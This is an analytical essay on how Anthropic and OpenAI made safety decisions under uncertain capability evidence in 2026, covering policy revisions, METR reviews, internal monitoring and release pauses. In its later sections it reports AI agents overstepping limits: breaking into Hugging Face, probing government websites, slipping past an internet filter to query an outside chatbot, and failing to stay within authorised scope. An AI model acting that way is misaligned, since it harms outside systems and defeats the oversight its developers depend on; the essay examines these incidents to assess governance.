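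A company learns little about a model it has switched off, so when it delays a decision to learn more, it usually runs the model under restrictions. The copies may still be able to do some harm, and the restrictions could spoil the test if they make it obvious to the model. OpenBrain accepted some of this risk by leaving Agent-4 running without its shared memory. If a model might be able to escape, a company could start with the copies that have the least access and allow more access only when it has a particular question to answer.

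Before the delay begins, the committee should also write down which results would lead it to release the model, which would lead it to stop using the model, and how long it will wait for those results. Otherwise people who want to continue can dismiss every warning sign as a false alarm, and people who want to stop can treat every clean result as evidence that the model is hiding its problems. If the second group cannot name any result that would reassure them, they are asking for a halt rather than a delay. That may be right if the potential loss is large enough, but they should then argue for a halt openly and say what would have to change before it could end.

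## What Anthropic and OpenAI decided on unclear evidence in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced decisions like OpenBrain's in 2026. Each company had specified in advance which abilities would trigger stronger safeguards, but couldn't be sure whether its new models had them. Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached its threshold for automated research. OpenAI decided to act because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability.

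### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back more capable models until it had safeguards to match, and other leading companies followed with similar policies. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relied instead on published plans for safety work and on regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

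The reason was competition. If one company stops while its rivals are close behind, the rivals may build the same models with less care. Amodei gave a longer version of this argument in November. He thinks a company with good safety practices encourages the rest of the industry to adopt them, and has more influence when it is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

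This is a serious argument, and it applies the delay rule to a case where the chance of falling behind is high. But the exception may cover nearly every situation that matters. If the few months that usually separate the leading American companies do not count as a significant lead, Anthropic would almost never have to pause. It would be least likely to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

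### METR accepts a conclusion but rejects the argument for it

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

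Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job, and all of them say no. With a sample that small, at the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 14% of all its researchers could still think the model can do their job.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR found that kind of acceleration at Anthropic in the autumn.

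METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. So Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but much of the evidence for this came after the model's release.

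The review also came late. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, had appeared in April.

### The August Risk Report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. The important threshold for automated research was an early warning, which Anthropic defined as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" (quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*). Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

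Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

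A test like this can show that a model is below a threshold only while the model still fails some of it. Once models pass all of it, the test cannot distinguish a model slightly above its level from one far above it. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how much faster its research was going, which are hard to make.

The company raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in its filters against requests about known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of that risk. A company can test a model thoroughly and still misjudge the danger, because its assessment also depends on safeguards it assumes are working.

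In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also thinks the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, should have used its power to request an outside review. He finds it odd that Anthropic left hacking out of its main categories of risk, though he understands the argument that hacking alone might not be catastrophic enough to include. OpenAI's most important decision of the summer was about hacking.

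Meanwhile, METR's staff were reviewing Anthropic's assessment of misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

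In September Anthropic published figures on the monitoring it had promised to have in place by the threshold. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, it must have blocked over 20,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

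These figures show that Anthropic had built a good deal of monitoring by the summer, but not how often the monitors miss something. The company could measure that only by planting bad behaviour for them to find. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power on safety, a figure it considers conservative.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before there is much danger. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much its progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group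 says*.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold (quoted by Mowshowitz).

The public figures are not enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the old pace, very close to the threshold of 2, and the statistical uncertainty extends well to either side. The answer also depends on what Anthropic means by a doubling.

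METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace before AI helped at all. If AI had already made research 10% faster during METR's comparison period, recent progress would be about 2.1 times the earlier pace. If Anthropic counts only the part of the acceleration that AI caused, which METR guesses is about 80%, the figure is about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore be above or below its threshold even if everyone accepts the data. METR's estimate also covers progress up to October, after the July models. "Plausible" seems about right, and Cotra's conclusion is firmer than the public evidence allows.

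Anthropic could have avoided some of this ambiguity by stating in advance which benchmarks it would use, which period it would compare them with and how it would separate AI's contribution from other causes. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish said the company's report on its pace would explain where Anthropic stands against its policy. To be useful, the report would need to cover how Anthropic interprets the threshold as well as how fast it thinks it is moving.

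### The measures of 30 November

Before that question was settled, Amodei announced measures that the threshold had not formally triggered. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

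Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. During the extra six weeks, Anthropic would move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It had planned to improve protection from theft by the early-warning threshold, so it was doing some of what it would have had to do if it had declared the threshold crossed.

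Two weeks is less than an eighth of the four-month correction cycle in the earlier example. That is enough time to run a good set of tests and perhaps to investigate something suspicious, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI. Automated researchers can also search for a fix to a familiar fault in a couple of days. But two weeks is far too short to fully correct an unfamiliar fault.

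The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If someone had noticed a fault in the July model as soon as it was finished and the correction had taken four months, the fix would have been ready in November, after both later models were finished. Waiting 14 days before using each model in research would not have changed that order.

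The wait is therefore mainly a chance to notice a fault before the model can pass it on. It helps only if a serious finding keeps the company from using the model until the fault is fixed. The six-week delay gives Anthropic more time, but it is only about a third of a cycle. If Anthropic named the results it was waiting for, outsiders could more easily judge whether it should end the delay in January.

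### OpenAI treats Astra as dangerous before it is sure

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

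In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High hacking capability, as a precaution. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face. By early August, OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, but did not know whether it could break into well-defended systems on its own.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

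On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, the first of its models to get that rating. It said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

The designation came 25 days after the warning. If OpenAI had waited to be sure, the internal work it paused on 7 August could have continued during that time with a model it later judged to be Critical. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company gaining something by acting before it was certain. It is not quite an independent test, because OpenAI judged both the warning and the outcome. OpenAI had also just been through an embarrassing incident, which must have made caution easier to justify inside the company.

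The designation did not stop the release. Refusing dangerous requests is a reasonable safeguard against customers who want to use Astra for attacks, but it does much less to stop the model from attacking outside systems without being asked, as Astra did in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could operate tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

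Press Trust of India reported that this agent was the reason for the wider pause. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. If one agent was the reason, the fix would be a better filter, but a summer of incidents would suggest a fault in how OpenAI trains its agents.

On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

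OpenAI responded to doubts about Astra's hacking ability by adding safeguards and releasing the model, but it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of doubts about its obedience. The difference makes sense, because a company can block customers' attempts to misuse a dangerous ability. It is much harder to guard against bad judgement by an agent that decides for itself which systems to access.

OpenAI loses less revenue by shelving a release when its previous model is already selling well, so this decision is weaker evidence of what it would do if it had nothing else to offer. Shelving a release also doesn't protect the public from models used inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so controls on internal use matter at least as much as decisions about release.

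### When "cannot rule out" is a good reason to act

OpenAI and Anthropic followed different rules in their August decisions. Under OpenAI's rule, a company acts unless it can show that its model is below the threshold. Under Anthropic's, it acts when it believes the model is above the threshold. A company that saw a 40% chance that its model was above the threshold would therefore act under OpenAI's rule but not under Anthropic's, even though the evidence was the same.

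Anthropic has used the stricter rule too. In May 2025 it added stronger protections to stop Claude Opus 4 from helping novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested such help "might be possible", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. If Anthropic had applied that standard to automated research in August, METR's "plausible" would have been more than enough to trigger the safeguards.

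This may be partly because the safeguards affect different people. Most customers never ask about biological weapons, so a filter on such questions is a small burden on the company. Stronger internal security and monitoring slow down the company's own researchers every day. Even so, the added burden would have been modest in August, because Anthropic already planned to introduce these safeguards and would only have had to do it sooner. It is hard to see a good argument for requiring strong evidence before taking that step.

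The rule is much less suitable for deciding whether to halt. Once models get the top score on every test, nobody can rule out that they are above the threshold, so a company that halted for that reason would not resume unless somebody built harder tests.

OpenAI's threshold has already lost some of its use for this reason. Since Astra is Critical for hacking, any stronger general model that follows it will probably be Critical too, so the label will not help OpenAI choose between them. It will then be more useful to ask whether the safeguards work. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its behaviour, which a threshold for hacking ability does not measure.

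### Whether thresholds bend under competition

Critics think these decisions depend too much on what is convenient at the time. Their best evidence is the history of Anthropic's policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including detailed tests for warning signs, by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without having published those tests.

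An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, which is true but less than it had promised. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception for when a competitor releases a risky system without comparable safeguards.

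Companies have good reasons to revise policies they wrote before they understood the systems, and some of Anthropic's early definitions were probably unworkable. But the revisions removed obligations just as those obligations were becoming burdensome, as one would expect if competition was driving the changes.

Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, since it has many times given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. He also says that when job candidates choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, other companies become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company. But he thinks it sometimes doesn't, and that by racing to stay ahead it encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

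The November delay supports Amodei to some extent. Anthropic put off training although no rule required it to and it had new shareholders to worry about, having gone public on 19 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's rise is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not punish the company for slowing down. Because the delay was voluntary, however, Anthropic could resume training in January whatever the state of its safety work.

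Outside evaluators are supposed to make that harder, but they depend on the companies too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic will give six METR staff access similar to employees', at the company's discretion. Bank examiners must meet far stricter standards of independence. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion thought METR's November report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

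METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which suggests that its dependence on the company has not silenced it. Others still cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena what Anthropic knows, including the full report. If lawmakers kept the details confidential, they could judge whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold without giving other companies the roadmap that McCandlish fears.
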